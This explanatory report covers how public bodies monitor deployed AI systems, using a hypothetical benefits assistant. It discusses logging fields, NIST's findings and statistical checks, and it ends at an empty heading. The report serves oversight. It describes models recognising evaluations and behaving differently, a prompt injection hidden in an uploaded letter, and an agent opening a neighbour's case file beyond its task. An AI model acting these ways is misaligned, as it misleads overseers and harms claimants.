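# Monitoring the behaviour of deployed AI systems, and who may inspect it in government

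## What a deployed AI system is and what it means to monitor it

A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with the instructions, data sources, tools and filters around it. Behaviour monitoring means recording the system's outputs, decisions and actions, and judging whether they were right. It differs from the older practice of infrastructure logging, which records events on servers, networks and accounts, such as logins, errors and response times. A chatbot can reply within a second from a secure, reliable server and still tell a widow that she has no claim to a payment she is legally entitled to. Public bodies have a particular interest in catching such errors because they are legally responsible for their decisions, even when a private company built the software.

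A hypothetical benefits agency runs an AI assistant on its website that handles 200,000 conversations a month. The assistant looks up the benefit rules, answers claimants' questions and can open a case file, which a caseworker then works on.

### The parts of the system and who runs them

Suppose a claimant types that her partner has started work and asks whether her payment will change. An input filter checks the message for abuse and attempts to manipulate the system. A search program then finds passages in the agency's rulebook that look relevant. The software combines these passages with the claimant's message and a set of standing instructions, which might forbid the assistant to promise a sum of money. Engineers call these instructions the system prompt. The software sends the combined text to the model, a program that produces language one small piece at a time. The model returns either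 an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, in this case the one that opens case files. An output filter checks the answer before it reaches the claimant. Every step runs on servers, which are called the hosting.

Several organisations usually share this work. The developer trains the model and decides when to replace it with a new version. A cloud host runs the model on its machines, unless the developer runs it. The vendor, which supplies the finished assistant to the agency, typically writes the standing instructions, connects the search program and sets the filters. The agency supplies the rulebook and owns the case system behind the tool. The division varies a good deal. Some agencies build the assistant themselves and do the vendor's work, and some developers sell directly to government and so act as the vendor too.

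A test of the model alone therefore covers only part of what the claimant deals with. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that modern AI systems rarely consist of one model working alone, and that failures can come from data collection or from the way the parts fit together. If the search program returns an outdated page, a good model will write a fluent, wrong answer from it. No single organisation sees the whole system, either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes earlier work which found that developers, hosts and providers each hold only partial information about a system in use. A developer may not know what its model is doing in a benefits office unless someone there monitors it and reports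 back.

### Logging, monitoring, audit and oversight

People who write about AI governance use the words logging, monitoring, audit and oversight loosely, sometimes interchangeably. Logging records what happened without judging it. Monitoring compares what happened with what should have happened, for as long as the system is in use. An audit is a bounded examination against a stated criterion, such as a statute or a contract, and is most credible when the examiner does not answer to the people who run the system. Oversight includes the authority to decide and to intervene.

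Suppose the benefits assistant starts quoting last year's savings limit. The log holds the conversations in which it did so. Monitoring is the weekly check in which staff notice that the old figure keeps appearing. Six months later, an auditor with the power to obtain the records might sample them and report how many claimants received advice that contradicted the regulations. Oversight is the manager's order to remove the outdated page and write to the people who relied on it.

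Some published frameworks also distinguish monitoring from related activities. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) lists automated logging, continuous monitoring, periodic audits and oversight board meetings separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into four steps (monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene), so monitoring is only one part of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI safeguards fail, gives a practical reason for the distinction: detection may leave a hazard in place if nobody who receives the warning can act on it. The same analysis adds that fixed permissions can stop some harmful actions without detection. An assistant with no access to the payments system cannot make a wrongful payment, even if nobody is monitoring it.

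The boundary between monitoring and audit is the least settled. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditing to run continuously after release, and they define it as the statistical problem of detecting violations of set constraints, which is close to what others call monitoring. A participant at one of NIST's workshops asked what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues record the question as open. Still, a useful way to distinguish an audit is that it needs a criterion to judge against. Vadlamani and colleagues recount the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US criminal courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than others. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each group. The two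 analyses used the same data but reached opposite conclusions because they applied different definitions of fairness. More logging would not have resolved the dispute, because somebody has to choose the standard before an audit can return a finding.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers and vendors test systems before release. These tests are useful, but they cover one version of a system, under chosen conditions, over a limited number of trials.

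Monitoring is difficult partly because the same input can produce different outputs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, a setting called temperature controls the draw, and at temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token, so that the output repeats exactly. But *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that the small model gpt-4o-mini still gave different outputs to an identical prompt about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time.

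Some of this variation comes from how the model is hosted. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature zero produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical once the engineers used software whose arithmetic does not depend on how many requests the server processes together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Changing the processor or the batch size made almost no difference to probabilities close to 0 or 1, but a significant one to those between 0.2 and 0.8, where no option is clearly the most likely. Differently worded texts can give the same answer, and none of these experiments measured how often correct advice became incorrect.

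Errors too rare to show up in testing can still occur often once a system is widely used. Suppose the benefits assistant gives seriously wrong advice in one conversation out of 2,000, and that the errors occur independently. A trial of 500 conversations before release would have a 78% chance of finding no such error. If the assistant then handled 200,000 conversations a month, it would make about 100 of these errors each month.

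The surroundings also change. Vadlamani and colleagues describe how a system's input data shift over time, how users adapt to its outputs, and how people find unplanned uses for it. They mention Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, as a case of unintended use. A gradual change in a system's inputs or in the quality of its outputs is usually called drift. For the benefits agency, drift might begin with the annual change in payment rates, or with an advice charity telling its clients which phrases get a case file opened fastest.

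Vendors also change the system themselves. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that they had to keep up with rapid releases and check, before new features in an existing product went live, that the features could be monitored and complied with policy. If a vendor replaces the model behind the assistant, the agency's earlier test results are for a system that no longer exists, even though claimants see the same web page.

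The remaining, newer problem is that some models can tell when someone is testing them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons why reliable testing before release has become harder. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability in *EvalDetectBench*, a project with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a real need or an assessment. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would yield 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families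 the newest model scored highest.

That result shows what models can do when asked. As Li and colleagues say, it does not show that models raise the question unprompted or behave differently because of the answer. Their transcripts of real use also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one provider's traffic. But they cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and its safety-related behaviour shifted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports that some leading systems have behaved differently when they noticed an evaluation. A model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should narrow their safety claims wherever someone has documented a gap between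 behaviour in recognised tests and behaviour in deployment-like conditions.

Records from real use offer a partial check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with deployment traffic by how often the model said it was being tested. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low count proves little. In a system like the benefits assistant, stale documents and quiet model updates will probably cause more wrong answers than test detection does. All of these problems are reasons to monitor the system while people are using it.

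### What NIST found in 2025

The fullest official survey of monitoring deployed AI systems so far is NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026. They wrote it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST unit that evaluates and studies advanced AI. The report lists three purposes for monitoring: to confirm that a system works reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences of using AI in new settings.

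The Center held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One brought together 33 specialists from federal agencies, another 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the last 157 members of a NIST consortium. These counts add up to 216, but the report's method appendix gives a total of over 250. The report credits about 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with a handful that its own specialists chose and following their references. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and the meeting chat. The result is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it cannot show how often deployed systems fail.

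Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as beginning once a system is at least partly operational. They define monitoring as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. This very broad definition covers much of what others would call logging or audit. They limit monitoring to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes matters such as how fast AI spreads through the economy. Within those limits they distinguish six categories, which the examples in the table apply to the invented benefits assistant.

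| Category | Question | Example from the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of answers that give the current savings limit |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages, slow replies, failed connections to the case system |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? | Whether claimants understand the answers they receive |
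| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | An uploaded letter with hidden instructions to the model |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and directives? | Whether the assistant gives notices that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether eligible people stop claiming after the launch |

Functionality, operational and security monitoring are therefore separate categories. An assistant can run without outages or intrusions and still give wrong advice, so the agency has to check the advice separately. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and one wrong answer about a savings limit could count under functionality, human factors and compliance. Operational and compliance monitoring made up a smaller share of both the workshop comments and the literature. This is awkward for public bodies because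 compliance monitoring would cover whether their decisions are lawful.

NIST's later work has kept a similar division without settling the boundaries between categories. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, proposed one workstream for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or from malfunctions such as hallucination. AI 800-4, by contrast, puts misuse under security.

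AI 800-4 sets no standard for agencies to comply with. It requires no records and specifies no error thresholds or monitoring schedule. In its announcement of 9 March 2026, *New Report*, NIST describes the document's main contribution as documenting challenges and reporting what experts think. The gaps it lists include the absence of trusted guidelines, and its open questions include how often to monitor and who should do it.

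## What infrastructure logs record and what behaviour records add

Organisations kept infrastructure logs long before they used AI. The logs mostly help engineers keep services available and help security staff spot intruders and, after a break-in, reconstruct what the attacker did.

### What the US federal rules ask for

For almost five years, the main federal rule on logging was *M-21-31*, a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in August 2021 to improve the investigation of cyberattacks. It sorted agencies' logging into four tiers, from "not effective" to "advanced". Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) cites an official finding that 20 of 23 agencies missed the August 2023 deadline for the top tier.

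OMB rescinded that memorandum on 22 May 2026 and replaced it with M-26-14. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, explains that some of the old requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use, were neither workable nor cost-effective for most agencies. The new memorandum is meant to help agencies monitor networks in real time and investigate attacks afterwards. Agencies must keep logs immediately searchable by security staff for six months and retrievable for a year.

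Vought also lists eleven activities that the logs must support. Staff must be able to tell which identity performed an operation, which network addresses were involved, which items someone opened, changed or destroyed, and whether anyone gained new privileges. Other activities include finding known signs of compromise, working out how an attacker got in and measuring how much data an incident affected. All eleven concern access, changes to systems, or attacks. Vought mentions AI only as something that attackers and defenders use. Agencies must hand logs to the FBI and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on request, but only after a known or suspected compromise, so an AI system that gave someone wrong advice about a benefit would not trigger this duty.

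CISA published its technical guidance for the memorandum in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the guidance centres on whether an agency can use its logs to detect and reconstruct an attack. It comes close to behaviour monitoring in one passage, on security staff who use AI to analyse logs. CISA wants them to keep the link between the original record and the AI's output, with enough detail for someone to review, reproduce and challenge the result. A claimant disputing the benefits assistant's advice would need much the same kind of record, but the passage is about the security team's own tools.

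The audit controls in NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls now in its fifth revision, are more flexible. AU-3 requires an audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. AU-2 leaves the choice of events to the organisation, so an agency could choose to log every answer from its assistant. *Observability / Structured Logging*, from the anonymous reference site iasecref, interprets the two controls this way and recommends logging the prompt, the model, the cost and the verdict. But an agency could probably satisfy both controls without storing any prompts.

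FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, has a process called continuous monitoring, which concerns the security of those services. It has traditionally consisted of monthly vulnerability scans, reports on weaknesses the provider has yet to fix, and a yearly independent assessment. FedRAMP began redesigning its procedures in 2025, so the details are changing, but the process still covers security.

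### One wrong answer, field by field

Suppose the savings limit for a benefit rose from $8,000 to $10,000 on 1 April. On 14 April a claimant signs in to the agency's website, tells the assistant she has $9,000 in savings and asks whether she can claim. The search program returns last year's page. The assistant tells her she is not entitled, and she signs out.

| Record | Field | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
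| Web log | Time and address | 14 April, 10:42:07; her network address |
| Web log | Request and result | A message to the chat page; status code 200, which means success |
| Web log | Size and speed | 2,140 bytes returned in 1.8 seconds |
| Account log | Identity | Her account number; correct password and one-time code |
| Account log | Session | Familiar device; signed in at 10:39, signed out at 10:46 |
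| Security alert system | Alerts | None |
| Behaviour record | Input | "I have $9,000 in savings. Can I claim?" |
| Behaviour record | Standing instructions | Version 12, which tells the assistant to answer only from the rulebook |
| Behaviour record | Retrieved document | "Savings limits", last year's edition |
| Behaviour record | Model version | The exact release that wrote the answer |
| Behaviour record | Tool calls | None |
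| Behaviour record | Output | "You are not entitled, because your savings are above the $8,000 limit." |

The web log, the account log and the alert system together accurately show that a legitimate user made a successful request. Someone checking whether the service was running or under attack would be right to look no further. Such records are fairly typical. *Prompt injection logging*, a blog post by the AI security software vendor Prediction Guard, says that raw logs from AI applications often contain status codes, request sizes and response times, but no fields for what the model did.

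The behaviour record contains the error and a good clue to its cause. The model followed its instructions and quoted the page it received, so the agency should fix the rulebook search before it blames the model. The empty tool-call field shows that the assistant opened no case file, so no caseworker will come across the mistake during routine work.

Still, the behaviour record does not label the answer as wrong, so a reviewer has to know that the limit is now $10,000. The record also does not show whether the claimant really has $9,000, or whether she gave up on her claim after reading the answer. The agency would have to check its case system or ask her.

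### What the OpenTelemetry conventions capture

How engineers set up their software largely determines how much of an AI system's behaviour is recorded. Many use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides a common format for reporting what programs do. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a call to a model. Linked spans form a trace, which records the path of one request through the system.

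OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines names for the fields in an AI system's spans. It marks some fields as required or recommended and others as "opt-in", which means they stay empty unless someone switches them on.

| Operation | Required or recommended, where available | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the model | Provider, model requested, model that responded, settings such as temperature, token counts, reason the output ended | Standing instructions, input messages, output messages, list of available tools |
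| Search for documents | Identifier of the data source | Search query, documents retrieved |
| Tool call | Name of the tool, identifier of the call | Arguments sent to the tool, result it returned |

OpenTelemetry's conventions exclude prompts and outputs by default because this content is often large and sensitive, storing it costs money, and regulations may restrict it. Developers can record no content, put it in the spans themselves, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, partly because an organisation can then control access to the conversations separately from access to the technical data.

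An agency that accepted the defaults would have a little more information about the conversation of 14 April than its web log contains. It would have the model's name, the number of tokens in and out, and the reason "stop", which means the model finished normally, but it would not have the $8,000 figure.

The opt-in fields can also contain less than their names suggest. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's full list of fields, sets an identifier and a relevance score as the minimum for each retrieved document, so the entry can omit the text. If the agency corrects its savings page in May and keeps the same identifier, a reviewer who follows the identifier in June will find the right limit and may not be able to tell where the assistant got the wrong one. The agency needs either a copy of the retrieved text or an archive of every version of the page.

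The list does include fields for recording a judgement of an answer: the name of a test, a score, a label such as "correct" or "incorrect", and an explanation. A person or another program has to supply that judgement. The conventions may also change. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, and TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, a vendor's blog post, reports that they are still in development there and that content capture is still opt-in.

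OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, has a verification standard for AI systems. A Japanese edition of its logging chapter, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, calls for logging the model version, the version of the standing instructions and the decisions of safety filters, but says not to log prompts or responses by default. It suggests keeping a hash of the input instead, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. The agency can use the hash to confirm that a copy of the claimant's question is genuine, but cannot use it to recover the question if nobody kept a copy.

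Some compliance products also avoid the content on purpose. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would continuously check an organisation's AI systems by reading their configuration, without taking in prompts. This protects privacy and could reveal unregistered AI systems, which an agency could not otherwise monitor. But it would only confirm that controls exist. The paper, which has several industry authors, notes that existing monitoring tools store inputs and outputs only "in some configurations".

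### Four cases that test the distinction

Suppose the developer replaces the model behind the benefits assistant without telling the agency, and the web address, account and status codes stay the same. Vought requires logs that reveal changes to an agency's equipment, but this change happens on someone else's machines. The most direct evidence is the field that records which model responded. An application may ask for "gpt-4", to use one of OpenTelemetry's examples, and get an answer from the dated release "gpt-4-0613". If that date changes, the agency can see that the model was replaced.

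This only works if the provider reports the release accurately, and the field is recommended, not required. A provider could also change a filter or its hosting software without changing the model's name. The agency would then have to detect the change by comparing answers across many conversations.

The account log is more useful than the conversation record for detecting a stolen password. It may show a sign-in from an unfamiliar device or country, or a series of failed attempts before the successful one. The conversation could look ordinary, since a thief and a claimant who has just moved house might both ask, "What address do you have for me?"

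The behaviour record becomes important once the agency knows about the theft. One of Vought's eleven activities is determining how much data an incident affected, and of what types. When an assistant discloses the data in a conversation, the web log records the number of bytes. The agency has to read the outputs to learn whether they contained a home address or the office opening hours.

An attacker can hide an instruction to an AI assistant in a document that the assistant retrieves, which security specialists call prompt injection. For example, an uploaded letter might contain, in white text on a white page, an order to mark the claim as urgent. The upload succeeds, and a virus scanner finds nothing because the file contains only words. Prediction Guard argues that a conventional alert rule cannot distinguish a harmless request to summarise a document from one that will deliver hidden instructions.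 The company sells a related product, but its point is sound, because such rules match known patterns and an attacker can word an instruction in too many ways to list.

A behaviour record shows the attack if it includes the text of the letter and the tool call that followed. If it included only a document identifier, the reviewer would see that the assistant had marked a claim as urgent, but not why. The agency needs the account log and the file store's log to find out who uploaded the letter and whether the same person uploaded others.

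An AI agent can use valid credentials outside its task. Suppose a claimant asks about her own payment and the assistant, while looking for an answer, also opens her neighbour's case file. The agency gave the assistant an account with permission to open any file, so the account log shows an authorised account performing an authorised action. An alert for unusual activity might go off if the assistant opened 400 files in an hour, but one extra file would almost certainly go unnoticed.

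The action is wrong because it does not match the task, which the account log does not record. The behaviour record shows the mismatch if it includes both the claimant's request and the arguments of the tool call. With OpenTelemetry's defaults, a reviewer would learn that the assistant used the tool for opening case files, but not whose file it requested. The case system's own log is still worth checking because a tool call is only a request, and that log shows whether the file actually opened.

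Infrastructure logs help in three of these four cases, so a behaviour record cannot replace them. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem well: general-purpose monitoring tools record what a system executes but do not show whether a jump in computing use is a normal data request or a successful jailbreak. Naik, Saroj and colleagues work for the company whose product the paper describes.

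### Records in pieces

Agencies rarely find a complete behaviour record in one place. At NIST's 2025 workshops, participants described difficulties with logging in distributed infrastructure, whose parts run on separate machines or with separate companies. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to operational monitoring, and cite research on why it is hard. Tools for collecting and analysing the traces of complex AI systems are immature, and when many agents are at work, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant. The passage gives no figures on how common or costly the problem is.

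For the benefits assistant, the vendor would probably hold the standing instructions and the search results. The developer or cloud host would know which model release answered, and the agency would have the account and case system logs. The record can be split even when there is only one supplier. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* tells administrators to switch on one log for prompts and completions, another for conversations with agents built in Copilot Studio, and an export of network traffic, then send all three to a central workspace. Missing a step leaves a gap that may go unnoticed until someone complains.

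Joining the separate records of a conversation requires a shared identifier and clocks that agree. Vought requires accurate, synchronised timestamps, but 200,000 conversations a month is one every 13 seconds on average, and far more at busy times, so a timestamp alone will often match several conversations. OpenTelemetry has a field for a conversation identifier, though developers whose applications manage the conversation history may have to add the identifier themselves. CISA warns in its guidance, as Help Net Security reports it, that moving records to a central store is worse than keeping them in several well-governed ones if the central store strips out context or adds long delays.

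The model version and the standing instructions are easy to lose, because neither appears in the conversation. A transcript without them can prove that the assistant gave wrong advice. It cannot explain why, because the output depends on all of these things together:

output = f(model version, standing instructions, retrieved text, conversation so far, settings, chance)

Suppose two transcripts from the benefits assistant, a week apart, both involve claimants with $9,900 in savings. The search program returned the correct page each time, but the assistant told the first claimant to apply and the second that she was probably too close to the limit to bother. During that week, the vendor deleted an instruction to encourage applications in borderline cases, and the developer released a new model. From the transcripts alone, the agency cannot tell whether either change caused the different answer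 or whether it was chance. If the records identify the model and instructions used each time, the agency can run the second question 100 times with each combination of the old and new versions and compare how often each answer appears. It cannot expect to reproduce the exact text, because these systems' output is partly random.

This kind of test also requires the old versions to exist. A label such as "version 12" doesn't help if the vendor has overwritten that version, and the developer may have withdrawn the old model. DeCarlo, in *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, recommends logging deployments and updates, including who changed the model and when. OpenTelemetry's full field list includes prompt name and agent version, but not prompt version. A vendor that edits its standing instructions would have to keep its own history of them or store their full text with each conversation.

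The agency can also use version records to work out whom to contact. If the discouraging answers began with one edit to the instructions, the agency can pull every conversation from that date onward and write to the claimants affected. Without a record of the version, it would have to search all its conversations for similar wording, and would miss answers that the model phrased differently.

A common standard might eventually settle which fields a record must have. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) describes a draft standard on AI system logging, linked to the EU AI Act's logging duties. The draft, which went out for formal comment in November 2025, covers both technical troubleshooting and longer-term oversight. Until such a standard is in force, an agency that wants records to include the model version, the instructions and the text of retrieved documents will generally have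 to ask for this before the system goes live, because nobody can add these details to the record of a past conversation.

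## Measuring behaviour across many interactions

A complete behaviour record is enough to establish what went wrong in one conversation, but not how often the same mistake happened that month. Nobody at the benefits agency can read all 200,000 conversations to find out, so the agency has to estimate the assistant's overall behaviour from a fraction of them.

### Grading a random sample

The most dependable method is to grade a random sample of conversations. Each month a program picks 1,500, and caseworkers who know the benefit rules mark the assistant's answers right or wrong. The sample has to be random because complaints, or conversations that a filter flagged, probably contain far more errors than the traffic as a whole. The agency also needs a written definition of an error. Two caseworkers should grade some of the same conversations, since a change in how strictly people mark can look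 like a change in the assistant.

In March the caseworkers find 30 conversations with a wrong answer, or 2%. With the usual 95% margin, the true rate is probably between 1.3% and 2.7%, which is 2,600 to 5,400 conversations a month. In April, after the savings limit changes, they find 53, or 3.5%. A two-proportion test compares that rise with the variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

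Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes, and p is the error rate in both samples combined (83 out of 3,000, or 2.8%). The rise is 0.0153 and the denominator is 0.0060, so z is about 2.6. If the true error rate had not changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur about once in 100 comparisons. The agency has good reason to think something got worse, but the test does not identify the cause.

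A real rise may still be small enough to accept. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend that hospitals decide in advance how large a fall in a model's performance they will accept, and then test whether the actual fall is larger. If the benefits agency accepts a rise of up to one percentage point, testing whether the rise exceeds that limit gives a z of only about 0.9 on the same samples, which is too low to show that it does.

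Many organisations have not set such a threshold. Rao and colleagues report that participants at NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) proposes thresholds that would determine whether a system is released or rolled back, but has not yet tested the scheme.

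Samples of 1,500 also often miss smaller changes. A rise from 2% to 3% would mean 2,000 more conversations with wrong answers every month, yet the test would reach the conventional cut-off (a z of 1.96) only about 40% of the time. Larger samples would help, but the caseworkers already spend 100 hours a month on grading, at four minutes a conversation. The agency should also compare each month with a fixed baseline as well as with the month before, because a slow decline may never produce a large monthly difference.

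Random samples are particularly poor at ruling out rare, serious failures. Suppose none of the 1,500 conversations contains one, such as advice to give up a payment that the claimant lives on. If such failures occur at a rate p, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an approximation known as the rule of three:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

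If the caseworkers grade 1,500 conversations and find no serious harm, the agency can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.2%. But a rate of 0.2% would still mean 400 seriously harmful conversations a month. To lower that limit to one in 2,000, the caseworkers would have to grade 6,000 conversations and find no serious harm, which would take 400 hours. It is more practical to search the records for likely trouble, for instance by pulling every conversation in which the assistant mentioned closing a claim. This can find failures but cannot show how common they are.

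### Comparing groups of claimants

An overall error rate of 2% can hide a much higher rate in a small subset of conversations. Suppose 6% of conversations are in Spanish. A sample of 1,500 conversations would include about 90 in Spanish, and if five of those had errors, the error rate for Spanish would be 5.6%. But with so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

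The agency can deal with this by sampling Spanish conversations separately. If it graded 500 of them and found the same error rate, the range would narrow to about 4% to 8%. It would then have to weight the Spanish results by their real 6% share of all conversations when calculating the overall error rate, or the extra conversations would distort it.

The agency should also compare groups on each kind of error separately. Telling an eligible person that she cannot claim does a different harm from telling an ineligible person that she can, and a group with an average number of errors overall might still have far more people wrongly told they cannot claim. To make these comparisons, the agency has to know who belongs to which group. A person's language is visible in the conversation, but age or disability may be recorded only in the case file, if anywhere.

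Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If the agency runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64% even when nothing is wrong. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control false alarms across many simultaneous tests. They also propose searching for the subgroup above a minimum size whose performance has fallen most, but they describe this as an open problem.

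### Replaying fixed questions

Each monthly sample contains different questions, which accounts for some of the difference between months. The agency can remove this variation by asking the live assistant the same questions repeatedly. Staff might write 300 questions with agreed answers, and a program could ask them every night through the public chat page, using dummy accounts so that it doesn't open real case files. The test has to run on the whole live system, because the model alone would never be given last year's savings page.

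Suppose the assistant answers 270 of 300 questions correctly on Monday and 259 of the same 300 on Tuesday, after the developer has replaced the model. Fourteen answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If the new model made no difference, each of the 17 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 80 times. The same fall between two unrelated samples of 300 would give a z-score of 1.4, which could easily be chance. Replaying the same questions is therefore a good way to detect an unannounced update, especially if the program asks each one several times to average out the randomness in the model's output.

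The method has some weaknesses. Three hundred tidy questions do not cover what claimants type, which may include misspellings and several problems at once. A vendor that knows the questions can adjust the assistant to pass, and some models can recognise a test. The agreed answers also need updating on the day the rules change, or the program will mark answers that give the correct new savings limit as wrong. The agency could keep a fixed core of questions for comparison and regularly replace the rest with ones based on recent conversations.

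### When the questions change

The agency can also monitor the traffic without grading any answers. Suppose it sorts conversations by topic and finds that the mix has shifted since the assistant was launched. A common measure of such a shift is the population stability index, or PSI:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Topic i's share of conversations is eᵢ in the baseline period and aᵢ now. The agency adds up the results for all topics.

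| Topic | Baseline share | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment dates | 50% | 35% | 0.0535 |
| Eligibility | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Changes in circumstances | 20% | 35% | 0.0839 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.1374 |

The index is about 0.14. Analysts often treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change, so 0.14 would justify a closer look. These cut-offs are only conventions, and the index can miss changes that matter. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that education's share of the tasks people gave Anthropic's assistant Claude grew from about 9% at the start of 2025 to more than 12% by August. With only two categories, education and everything else, a rise from 9% to 12% would give an index of about 0.01, even though education's share had grown by a third.

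The PSI detects only changes in the inputs, and the assistant might handle the new mix well. The overall error rate can also rise without the assistant getting worse on any topic. If it makes errors in 1% of conversations about payment dates, 2% of those about eligibility and 4.5% of those about changes in circumstances, the shift in the table would raise the overall rate from 2% to 2.5%, an increase about a third as large as the one the caseworkers found in April. The agency would have to compare error rates within each topic to see whether the answers had got worse.

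The assistant's answers can also become wrong while the PSI stays at zero. When the savings limit rises to $10,000, for example, claimants may go on asking the same questions, but the assistant's old answers are no longer correct. Dolin and colleagues use "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs and "concept drift" for a change in the right answer to the same input. They recommend separate tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance, because evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

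### Missing reference answers

Grading and replaying both require someone to know the right answer. A caseworker can look up the savings limit. But if a claimant asks whether occasional money from her brother counts as income, the answer may depend on facts she has not mentioned, and experienced caseworkers may disagree. The agency's formal decision might settle the question weeks later, or it might never come if she gives up on her claim after reading the assistant's answer.

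Rao and colleagues list the lack of high-quality reference answers, which engineers call ground truth, as a barrier to checking whether systems still work as intended. They quote Dolin and colleagues, who write that such answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. They also cite research finding that evaluators without reference answers often cannot reliably tell whether a language model's output is correct.

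Dolin and colleagues propose several ways to use fewer reference answers. One is active labelling, in which experts grade the cases likely to be most informative, such as those where several models disagree. The benefits agency could put each question to three models and send the conflicting answers to a caseworker. This should find more errors per hour of grading, but the selected questions are harder than average, so the error rate on them would overstate the assistant's overall error rate. To estimate the overall rate, the agency would still need a random sample or a statistical correction for how it chose the cases.

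Another option is a surrogate label, an outcome that is easier to obtain than the right answer and tends to correlate with it. Medical researchers use billing codes, or 30-day hospital readmission in place of 90-day readmission. The agency might count how many people phone its helpline within a week of using the assistant. Dolin and colleagues warn that such substitutes can be noisy and become less reliable over time. If the helpline's waiting times doubled, for example, fewer people would get through and the assistant would seem to have improved. Language models can also do some of the grading, but they make errors too.

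These proposals need testing on systems like the benefits assistant. Dolin and colleagues' position paper is about models that predict a diagnosis or a risk, and they say their framework does not yet cover the random outputs and hallucinations of generative systems. Monitoring is often missing even for these simpler models. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

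### Complaints and overturned decisions

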